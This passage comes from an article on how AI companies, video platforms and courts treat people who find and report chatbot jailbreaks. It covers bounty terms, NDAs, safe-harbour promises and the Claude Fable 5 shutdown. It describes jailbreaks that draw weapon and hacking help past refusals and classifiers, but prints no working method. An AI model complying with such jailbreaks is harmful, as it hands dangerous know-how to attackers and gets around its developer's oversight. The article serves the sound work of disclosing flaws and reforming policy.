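Companies were keen to hear about flaws that let someone steal data or copy a model, but much less keen to hear about flaws that make a model produce text it shouldn't. The 27 percent acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only 11 mentions, because most policies did not address the subject. An omission doesn't always mean that a company will refuse a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy did not mention AI flaws. But someone who finds a flaw can't tell from such a policy whether the company will act on a report.

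The counts are also becoming outdated, because the study's data end in August 2025 and companies' rules on AI flaws can change quickly. At least twenty companies changed theirs in 2024. Piao and colleagues also couldn't examine private programmes, which OpenAI and Anthropic use for the most dangerous jailbreaks.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has long kept jailbreaks out of its public bounties. In 2023 it asked people to report model safety problems through a separate form because such problems were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

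On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not ordinary security flaws. It covers prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and ways of evading account bans. SecurityWeek put the top reward at $7,500. Jailbreaks are out of scope; OpenAI's example is one that makes a model use rude language.

OpenAI may make an exception if a flaw leads directly to user harm and the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks are likely to qualify, since OpenAI has objected that they have no discrete fix.

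OpenAI treats biology differently. In 2025, it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got its model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, starting from a fresh conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a later version of this contest into a permanent private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants have to give their name, affiliation and experience, so a YouTuber with no record in security may not get in. Those OpenAI accepts have to sign an NDA.

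*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports and that its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay's most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also suggested that too few people might know about the programme or that OpenAI might be defining eligible flaws narrowly to save money. Excluding jailbreaks would also reduce the number of rewarded reports, whatever OpenAI's motive.

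OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that from November an exceptional critical flaw could earn a base reward of $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses, such as those for a high-quality report. The maximum is more than three times the top reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

### Anthropic

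Anthropic has been paying for jailbreaks since at least 2024, when it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safety system. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar test of the company's classifiers in 2025, with rewards of up to $25,000. That programme was open for only about a week, according to the forum essay. Its successor offers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of harmful biological questions. It accepts only people with relevant experience, and they must sign an NDA.

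The rules for jailbreaks that help with computer attacks are much looser. In July 2026, after the US government acted on Amazon's report about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set up a programme for such jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies whose models have the same weakness.

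Anthropic does not pay for these reports. This is hard to reconcile with its argument, noted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, that the lack of well-paid reporting channels is itself a risk because someone with a powerful jailbreak might sell it on a black market.

People who find other jailbreaks can email Anthropic. As of May 2026, the rules of its ordinary bug bounty exclude jailbreaks but give an address for reporting them and ask for enough detail to repeat the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are therefore too sweeping when they write that a finder outside the bounties has nowhere to disclose a weapons jailbreak safely, if "safely" only means "privately". If it also means without legal risk, they may be right. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but both promises are in a policy that excludes jailbreaks,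 so someone who reports one can't be sure they apply.

In the same policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish the security flaws they find. But it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation from the company, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. Google's Project Zero now announces the existence of each flaw within about a week of reporting it, which this rule would not allow.

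### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

Piao and colleagues put Google, Microsoft and Meta among the nine companies that did the most to encourage reports of AI flaws. They judged each company on how clearly it explained its rules and how well it helped people test its products, so a company could make the list and still reject reports of jailbreaks.

Google's reward program rejects reports of jailbreaks. The forum essay lists what the program does pay for, such as attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions or leak a user's email, with a maximum reward of $20,000. For jailbreaks, Google relies on reporting tools built into its products, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two. The thumbs-down button let them label an answer as unsafe, but they received no acknowledgement. The form for reporting unlawful content carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Both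 tools are for reporting a single bad answer and have no place to explain a method that produces thousands of them.

Microsoft changed its rules on AI flaws more often than any other company in the study, and it publishes a separate table for rating their severity. Piao and colleagues do not record whether Microsoft accepts reports of jailbreaks. Meta excludes them, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and has complained that some AI flaws "cannot consistently be reproduced".

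SpaceXAI's bounty also excludes problems with its models, but its policy gives an email address for reporting them. Rich Barton-Cooper sent his chemical-weapon report to that address and received only an automated reply. Someone at the company may have read his email and fixed the problem without telling him, but he couldn't know whether that had happened, so he couldn't judge whether waiting longer would achieve anything.

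The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gave SpaceXAI a D- for risk assessment and Meta a D+, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+. These grades are a poor guide to reporting channels, since Google doesn't pay for jailbreak reports but got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do.

The table below shows each programme's terms for someone who has found a jailbreak. A dash means that the programme doesn't take reports of jailbreaks.

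| Programme | Jailbreaks in scope | Pay | NDA | Right to publish | Right to tell other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | No, with rare exceptions | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI security bounty | No | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal, biology | Up to $50,000 | Yes | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic weapons bounty | Universal, biology | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
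| Anthropic cyber programme | Computer attacks using Fable 5 | None | No | Yes, after coordinating the timing | Yes |
| Anthropic email address | Any | None offered | None mentioned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | No, only in-product forms | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | No | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI email address | Any | None offered | None mentioned | Unclear | Unclear |

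No programme in the table offers both payment and a clear right to publish. The video maker in the earlier example, whose prompt got three companies' chatbots to help with computer break-ins, would have a good channel for reporting it only if one of those chatbots was Fable 5.

### Why companies leave jailbreaks out

In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, Google objected that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely might be impossible. It also said that fixes require long-term work.

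The point about the user's own session is correct about account security, since a jailbreak doesn't expose anyone else's data. But a policy designed to protect users will overlook victims outside the conversation. Piao and colleagues argue, in the companies' favor, that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter. But spell-checkers don't come with safeguards against abusive letters, whereas a company that trains its chatbot to refuse weapons questions has taken on the job of preventing those answers and needs to know when the training fails.

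A better objection is that jailbreaks are hard to fix, but OpenAI's own biology bounty shows a way around this. The company sets the questions in advance, so both sides know what counts as success, and it pays for a universal jailbreak whether or not it has a complete fix. The need for long-term work is a good reason not to promise a fix by a particular date, but it doesn't explain why a company would refuse to read the report.

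Some companies want flaws they can reproduce reliably. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, and its announcement applies this rule only to prompt injection. The forum essay treats it as a rule for every report and objects that a terrorist group needs only one success. The objection would be sound if the rule covered jailbreaks. If a prompt works 5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). A company might still stop the attacker by noticing the repeated attempts.

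Checking reports also takes time, and AI has made them much easier to write. GitHub, which hosts software projects, responded by splitting its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Weapons jailbreaks are especially hard to check, because someone with the right training has to judge whether the answer would work. It is therefore reasonable for a company to screen applicants for a paid programme, though it could still give everyone else a form for submitting a transcript and the number of successful attempts.

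Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies leave reports unanswered partly for fear of lawsuits, since an unanswered report leaves less of a record. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited their liability, then backed away after public criticism. But OpenAI has also gone further than most companies in paying for jailbreak reports, so fear of lawsuits can't explain much of the difference in how companies treat them.

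### The dispute over NDAs

Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without the company's express consent. OpenAI's 2025 terms restricted disclosure of all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such agreements protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

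They accept that a finder should keep a dangerous jailbreak secret until the company has had time to fix it. After that, the finder can disclose that the jailbreak existed, though the prompt itself may need to stay secret.

The NDAs could leave people less safe. Suppose a tester submits a prompt to OpenAI, then discovers that it also gets dangerous biological information out of Claude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether she may tell Anthropic. If she stays silent to avoid breaching the NDA, Anthropic can't fix a weakness that someone else may find.

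Anthropic expressly allows such warnings in its cyber programme. It could argue for stricter rules in biology, because a leaked prompt might contribute to a pandemic. That risk would be a good reason to control who sees the prompt, but another company's safety team is one of the few groups that needs to see it.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, raised similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One wrote that the work matched their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled testers stayed away. OpenAI doubled the reward a few months later, perhaps to attract more skilled testers or because the jailbreaks had become harder to find.

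A bounty's NDA binds only the people who join the bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers post on X instead, so the strictest secrecy rules apply to the people most willing to cooperate.

They propose a narrower agreement that would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Testers could also notify governments and any other company whose model has the same weakness. This would keep nearly all the protection that secrecy offers, and a company that rejected it would have to explain what else it wanted to keep secret.

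### Who decides how serious a report is

A company that receives a report of a jailbreak usually also decides how bad it is, often by rules the finder can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down a successful jailbreak. The same jailbreak may also count as critical at one company and minor at another.

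Anthropic's draft severity scale is a start, but it covers only computer attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish rules detailed enough for a specialist to check a severity grade. A finder who disagreed with the grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. An easier step, suggested in the forum essay, is to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with the dangerous details removed.

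Attackers might learn from detailed rules for biology which answers a company considers most dangerous, but companies can probably be somewhat open about these rules. According to the essay, a public form that Anthropic used in 2025 included a specific question about a biological weapon, and a jailbreak had to get Anthropic's models to answer it.

### Open contests

People without credentials can also submit jailbreaks through contests. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run a public platform called the Arena since September 2024, where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that about 15,000 people had joined its Discord community. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

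Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with exercises for beginners, training certificates and a way for top performers to get paid testing work.

 

Its largest contest so far, on prompt injection against AI agents, opened the same day with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Google and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their own programmes.

The Arena is a good place to learn, and its test environments are separate from systems that people depend on. It uses NDAs only in private contests, where vetted participants sometimes attack models without safeguards. But contests don't solve the reporting problem. The organisers choose the targets and dates, so a contest is of little use to someone who happened to find a jailbreak on a different subject months earlier.

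Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models. In the first contest, attackers usually broke models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day, and some Chinese open-weight models within minutes. Companies have since made their models much more robust, and attacks on agents take more technical skill. If fewer people can find serious jailbreaks, companies lose more each time one of those people decides that reporting isn't worth the trouble.

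### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that reports eventually go to an independent organisation instead of to each company. It would accept reports all year, check the finder's identity, and ask outside specialists to confirm that the AI's answers were dangerous. It would then alert every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable attempt at a fix. When the embargo ended, the finder would get public credit and a reward from a fund the companies paid into.

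The video maker who needs to warn three chatbot companies could send the organisation one report instead of sending three separate ones, including one to a company that never answered. The organisation could also vouch, independently of the companies, that the jailbreak was real. It would publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long each model's maker took to fix them, so outsiders could compare companies and perhaps learn whether a private report with a deadline gets a jailbreak fixed as fast as a viral video does.

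The plan has weaknesses too. A store of working jailbreaks for every leading model would attract thieves, and one breach could expose all of them. Identity checks would put off people who work under pseudonyms. The companies would also be paying for the body that grades them, so it would need funding they couldn't withdraw after a bad report.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share safety information with one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to use this arrangement to share information about jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it.

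In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to the CERT Coordination Center. People who find a flaw no longer have to work out which department of which company to contact.

FLARE-AI is still at an early stage, and it can't make a company reply. With ordinary software, the centre's advisories put pressure on companies because customers read them and demand a fix. An advisory about a dangerous jailbreak would have to leave out the prompt, but it could name the model, describe the kind of harm and give the date the company received the report. SpaceXAI might have found such an advisory harder to ignore than an email from one researcher.

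## What video platforms and the law allow

Someone who reports a jailbreak to a company and gets no reply might post a video of it. The platform can take the video down, and the company can close her account or sue her. She can't easily predict these outcomes because YouTube's and TikTok's rules on hacking don't mention AI jailbreaks, and it is unclear whether jailbreaking a chatbot breaks US law.

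### YouTube's rules

YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* bans content that encourages dangerous or illegal activities that risk serious physical harm or death. Its hacking clause bans demonstrations of how to use computers "with the intent to steal credentials, compromise personal data, or cause serious harm". The policy does not mention jailbreaks.

The clause could refer to the presenter's intent or to the purpose of the technique. Under the first reading, someone who shows a jailbreak to warn people does not break the rule, however dangerous the jailbreak is. Under the second, a prompt that gets a chatbot to write password-stealing software would break the rule even in a well-meant video. A prompt that only makes a chatbot swear does not break the rule under either reading.

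An earlier version of YouTube's policy was stricter. In July 2019, it listed "showing users how to bypass secure computer systems" as an example of banned content, according to 9to5Google's *YouTube no longer allows ‘instructional hacking and phishing’ videos*. That wording applied regardless of intent and fits a jailbreak video quite well.

The current wording is more lenient toward honest presenters, but intent does not reliably predict harm. YouTube's ban on instructional theft also depends on intent, and the clips behind the Kia and Hyundai thefts taught people to steal cars regardless of why they were posted.

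Other parts of the policy could apply to a jailbreak video too.

| What YouTube bans | A jailbreak video that might break the rule |
|---|---|
| Instructions for killing or severely harming people, including bomb-making | One that leaves a chatbot's weapon instructions readable on screen |
| Instructions for phishing | One that shows how to make a chatbot write messages that trick people into revealing personal details |
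| Showing how to get paid software or services without paying | One that unlocks a chatbot's paid features |
| Unsafe use of weapons | One in which a robot fires at somebody |

The last row is the most relevant to InsideAI's BB-gun video. YouTube bans the use of weapons without proper safety precautions, but it may age-restrict, rather than remove, a video of adults using tasers on themselves or on willing participants. A moderator would probably object more to the gun than to the role-play prompt.

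YouTube applies the policy to descriptions, comments and external links as well as to the video itself. The policy also covers telling viewers aloud to visit another site. If showing a prompt on screen would break the rules, so would linking to a Discord server that hosts it.

YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, and for content in the public interest. One of its examples is a documentary that shows drug use in a community and discourages it, but does not explain how to make or buy the drugs. This is similar to showing how an AI model fails when jailbroken without showing the method. YouTube also warns that a news report on choking games may be acceptable even though clips from it, posted out of context, are not. A thirty-second clip from a careful jailbreak video could therefore break the rules even if the full video did not.

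For videos of dangerous acts, YouTube does not accept "Don't try this at home" as sufficient context and asks for something more useful, such as an explanation of the injuries that can result. For a jailbreak video, the equivalent might be explaining what the failure does and doesn't prove.

YouTube's policy does not require creators to tell the AI's maker first or wait for a fix. A video could therefore comply with the policy and still reveal a working universal jailbreak on the day someone found it. Google owns YouTube and also makes the Gemini chatbot, so it is in an awkward position when a video shows a jailbreak of Gemini.

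### TikTok's rules

TikTok's hacking rule is narrower than YouTube's. ConductAtlas' *Platform Security Prohibition* (2026) recorded in July that the rule forbids attempts to "hack, reverse-engineer, or otherwise compromise TikTok's systems". It covers only TikTok's own systems, so a video about jailbreaking ChatGPT does not break it.

TikTok has other rules that depend on what the chatbot produces. In a 2025 submission to a parliamentary panel in Jersey, TikTok said that its terms bar instructions for committing a crime. Its 2024 guidelines banned instructions for making firearms or regulated substances. A video that showed readable instructions for either would have broken that rule, whether they came from a chatbot or a book. According to TikTok's *Enforcement* (2024), the platform allowed exceptions for educational, documentary and satirical content.

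TikTok announced that it would replace its guidelines on 24 September 2026, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *Community Guidelines* (2026). Anyone planning a jailbreak video should check the new text.

### Mistaken removals

Complying with the rules does not guarantee that a video will stay up. In July 2019 YouTube gave a strike to Null Byte, a channel that teaches computer security to aspiring ethical hackers, and the strike stopped the channel from uploading for a week. After the channel complained publicly, YouTube restored its videos, including the one behind the strike. According to 9to5Google, YouTube said that the removal was a mistake and that its timing, which coincided with the new examples in YouTube's policy, was a coincidence.

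In 2025 YouTube removed two videos in which Rich, who runs the channel CyberCPU Tech, explained how to install Windows 11 on unsupported computers or without a Microsoft account. YouTube said the videos encouraged dangerous or illegal activities that risked serious harm or death. When Rich appealed, the company did not explain how installing Windows could cause such harm, as Dantonio reported in *YouTube Removes Windows 11 Installation Guides, Calling Them 'Harmful'*. YouTube later restored the videos.

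TikTok has also removed videos by security teachers. In Motherboard's *TikTok Is Removing Educational Hacking Videos*, Jonathan Boring said that TikTok "almost always" took down videos closely connected to hacking. He said it often restored them, but a suspension lasted three days and an appeal could take more than 48 hours. According to VPNOverview, TikTok replied that it makes exceptions for educational content.

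These cases show that a written exception is not much help if nobody applies it before a video is removed. In 2025 TikTok said that automation accounted for more than 85 percent of its removals, according to Social Media Today. Recognising the word "jailbreak" may be easier to automate than judging whether a presenter has withheld the prompt. The cases do not show how often platforms make mistakes, because creators have reason to complain only when they lose a video.

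A first violation on YouTube usually brings only a warning, but three strikes within 90 days can end a channel. YouTube can also close a channel after a single case of severe abuse. Creators with large channels have much more to lose than those with new accounts, so these penalties are likely to deter them more.

### Proven Industries v. McNally

Companies can also sue to get a video removed. Proven Industries, a Florida lock maker, tried this in 2025 against Trevor McNally, a YouTuber with about 3.65 million subscribers.

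The dispute began with a promotional video for one of Proven's trailer locks, which sold for about $130. When somebody suggested that McNally try the lock, the company replied that he only went after cheap ones. McNally posted a short video in which he swung his legs, drank from a juice box, cut a thin strip from a drinks can and slid it into the lock to open it.

Proven sent takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that copyright owners use to get material removed from websites. McNally responded with three more videos about its products, according to Boing Boing (2025). In May the company filed a complaint with eight claims, including copyright infringement, defamation and false advertising. It also asked for an emergency injunction, a court order that would have made McNally take down his videos before any trial and stop posting new ones about its locks.

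The copyright claim concerned a clip from Proven's promotional video that McNally had used in his own. Proven's other main complaint was that he had made the attack look like "child's play" by leaving out the work of taking a lock apart beforehand and cutting a shim to precise dimensions. The Locksmith Journal's *McNallyOfficial Sued by Proven Industries For Lock Bypass Video!* replied that McNally had made the tool and opened the lock in a single unedited take.

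The hearing on 13 June went badly for Proven. One of its own employees had watched the videos and repeated the trick. Vice's *This Lock Company Tried Suing a Guy for Picking Its Lock* reports that McNally's lawyer asked him whether it had occurred to him to fix the lock instead of suing. Dangerfield wrote in *Proven Industries vs McNally* that the employee was an engineer who had never picked a lock before. He presumably knew the product well, so his success does not prove that any viewer could do it, but it made it very hard to keep claiming that McNally had faked something.

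Judge Mary Scriven refused the injunction. By the Locksmith Journal's account, she thought McNally's promotional clip was covered by fair use, the US rule that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism. He had turned an advertisement into mockery of the product, and his tone and gestures made the criticism clear without spoken commentary. She also rejected the argument that he had misled viewers by leaving out technical explanation, and held that the law protects people who expose a product's flaws even if this disrupts the company's marketing.

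Chris Dangerfield, who wrote both the magazine's account and the blog post, sells lock-picking tools and openly sided with McNally, so both pieces call for some caution. The written order in *Proven Industries Inc v. McNally* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) contains no reasoning of its own and refers back to the hearing. It also allowed Proven to file an amended complaint addressing the judge's concerns.

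Proven instead dropped the case without prejudice, which means it can sue again. It then asked the court to seal most of the record, including the hearing transcript. The Locksmith Journal's *McNally vs Proven Industries Court Drama Gets Crazier* reported that the company blamed McNally's followers for death threats, racial abuse and the publication of private details. Many of the documents were already online, so sealing them would have hidden very little.

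### How far the lock case helps a jailbreaker

In refusing the injunction, the judge decided only that the company had not justified an order before trial. The case ended before a verdict, and an oral ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts. Vice wrote that the court had ruled McNally's video to be fair use and accurate, which makes the decision sound more final than it was.

The case is still encouraging for someone who films a real failure. Proven said the video had led to product returns, bad reviews and lost sales, but true criticism is not defamatory just because it costs a company money. An AI company that sued over a jailbreak video would face the same difficulty if its own engineers could repeat the jailbreak.

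A misleading edit would greatly weaken the presenter's position. If she tries a prompt 50 times, succeeds once, and posts only the success under a title claiming that the chatbot will always obey, the company could make Proven's argument about missing context with better evidence than Proven had. She can protect herself by keeping the full recording, stating the number of attempts, and naming the model version she tested.

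The lock case is less useful to her for two reasons. McNally attacked locks he had bought, as the codes of hobby lock-pickers allow, and he did not need an account with Proven to do it. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot has accepted the company's terms, so the company may be able to claim that she broke a contract while making her video, even if everything in it is true.

The court considered whether McNally had treated Proven unfairly. Proven did not sue on behalf of anyone whose trailer had been stolen, so the court didn't have to decide what a creator owes to strangers when viewers misuse a method. With a dangerous jailbreak, that question would matter more than whether the creator had treated the company unfairly.

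### Account bans and computer-crime law

The most likely penalty for jailbreaking a hosted model on camera is losing the account. AI companies' terms typically forbid users to get around safeguards, and the presenter's own video is evidence of the violation. OpenAI didn't need to go to court to cut off the engineer who connected ChatGPT to a rifle.

A researcher who is banned may lose the access her work depends on. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who reveal flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that researchers have lost accounts and that some worry about hurting their chances of a job at the companies.

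Criminal charges are less likely. The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break this law when he looked up a licence plate for money, because he was allowed to search the database he misused. A person exceeds authorised access only by getting into a part of the computer that is off limits to them.

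On that reasoning, a subscriber who types a clever prompt has a good defence, because she is using the service in the ordinary way and only the answer is forbidden. The company could argue that its safeguards put some information off limits, and it is unclear how a court would rule. Her defence would be much weaker if the jailbreak exposed other customers' data or let her run commands on the company's servers.

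In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking charges under this law for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. The policy less clearly covers someone who tests whether a chatbot will write something hateful. It also doesn't stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting under their own laws.

### The 2024 copyright decision

US copyright law creates another possible risk. Section 1201 of the DMCA generally forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

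In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to test the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. They wanted to study harmful outputs from generative models, including biased or sexually explicit ones, and said section 1201 discouraged them because companies used measures such as account checks. Opponents replied that the proposal was so broad it could cover Blu-ray players, and that the researchers had not clearly explained which measures they needed to get around.

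The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the government on communications policy, supported an exemption. It thought that section 1201 would not apply to most of what the researchers wanted to do but that certain prompts might count as circumvention. It also accepted academics' statements that the law was having a "chilling effect" on their work.

The Librarian followed the Register's advice to reject the proposed exemption for AI security research. According to the Federal Register (2024), the Register agreed that the research was important but found that section 1201 was not the main obstacle to it. The companies that run the platforms can shut out researchers even if copyright law grants them an exemption. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgment on the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed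 AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

The decision therefore did not make jailbreaking illegal, but it left open whether a prompt can ever count as circumvention. The Register's reasoning also supports the view that bans are the more serious practical problem, which only the companies or Congress can solve.

She considered only generative AI offered as an online service. People who test an open-weight model on their own computers have no account to lose, though the model's licence may still restrict what they do with it.

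### Instructions that lead to harm

If a viewer uses a published jailbreak to hurt someone, the victim may try to sue the video's creator. US law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the creator would bear most of the risk.

American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers responsible for what readers do. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a federal appeals court overturned a verdict against the magazine over the death of a 14-year-old who had apparently imitated a dangerous practice described in one of its articles. The article had warned readers not to try the practice, and the court found that the article had not incited anyone.

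Ten years later, in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, another appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A presenter who warns viewers about a chatbot has made no such concession and would be much closer to Hustler's position.

Intent also matters under a federal law on bomb-making and weapons of mass destruction. The law makes it a crime to teach people how to make such weapons with the intent that someone use them in a violent federal crime, or to teach a particular person while knowing that he plans to use them that way. An honest demonstration would not meet either condition, but a presenter who takes private questions could learn that a viewer is planning such a crime, and teaching that viewer could then meet the second condition.

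These rules give a creator another reason to keep the chatbot's answer off the screen. A viewer who sees only the prompt still has to run it, get a usable answer and act on it. Publishing the weapon instructions themselves is much closer to publishing Paladin's manual, even though a chatbot wrote them.

### Safe-harbour promises

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its system in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major developer of general-purpose AI models offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

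On 20 January, the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) added a standard promise that companies can make to AI researchers, alongside its existing one for ordinary security research. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says the AI version covers tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to bypass its safety measures. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. This should also help protect researchers under computer-crime law, since the main offence depends on a lack of authorisation.

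New programmes on HackerOne get the ordinary promise automatically, but companies have to opt in to the AI promise. A tester can look for a badge on the programme's page before she starts. To turn the AI promise off later, a company has to ask HackerOne, which says companies should not withdraw protection from research already done.

A company could adopt the promise and still refuse to pay for jailbreaks, or exclude them from its bounty programme altogether. The promise also can't bind prosecutors or another company whose model has the same weakness.

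A video maker may have trouble meeting HackerOne's definition of good faith, which requires her to access the system "solely" to test, investigate or correct a flaw, to avoid harming the public, and to use what she learns mainly to improve safety. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for a sponsored video has at least one other purpose. HackerOne recommends that a company not decide alone whether research was in good faith, which gives her some protection if she and the company disagree. The promise is also meant for people who disclose flaws ethically, so she would be unwise to rely on it if she posted a working prompt without telling the company.

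### A comparison with Britain

Parliament passed Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act, in 1990 without a defence for good-faith research. The basic offence covers access that a person knows is unauthorised, so permission from the system's owner matters a great deal. Some British organisations give permission in advance, and HackerOne names the Ministry of Defence as one that offers researchers a safe harbour.

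Section 3A of the Act could also apply to publishing a prompt. It makes it a crime to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer-misuse offence, even if the supplier doesn't want this to happen. A British creator who posted a prompt that reliably made a chatbot write malware, and who expected some viewers to use it, would therefore be taking a legal risk even if she meant well. She would be much safer if she showed viewers that the chatbot had complied but sent the prompt only to the company.

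## What the public and governments do after a demonstration

People who publish jailbreaks often say that voters and officials need to see AI systems fail. The fullest test of that argument so far is the case of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. In June 2026, a viral jailbreak claim and a private jailbreak report about the model appeared within days of each other, and the US government forced the model offline in response to the private report.

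### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so it had much stronger safeguards. When its classifiers blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

Pliny the Liberator soon claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 and obtained useful information from it about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said some of the answers in Pliny's screenshots had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had got around the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that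 guard against the worst misuse.

Anthropic was using a narrow definition of a jailbreak. Trained refusals are safeguards too, so getting past them is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if it does no harm. But Anthropic's point about the screenshots is a problem for anyone who judges from them. Opus 4.8 takes over blocked requests, so an answer in a Fable 5 conversation may have come from the older model.

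Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had meanwhile found a different way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

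At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company. An export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from using the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

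Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The company wanted to show it had already solved the problem, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency disagreed and asked for more. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

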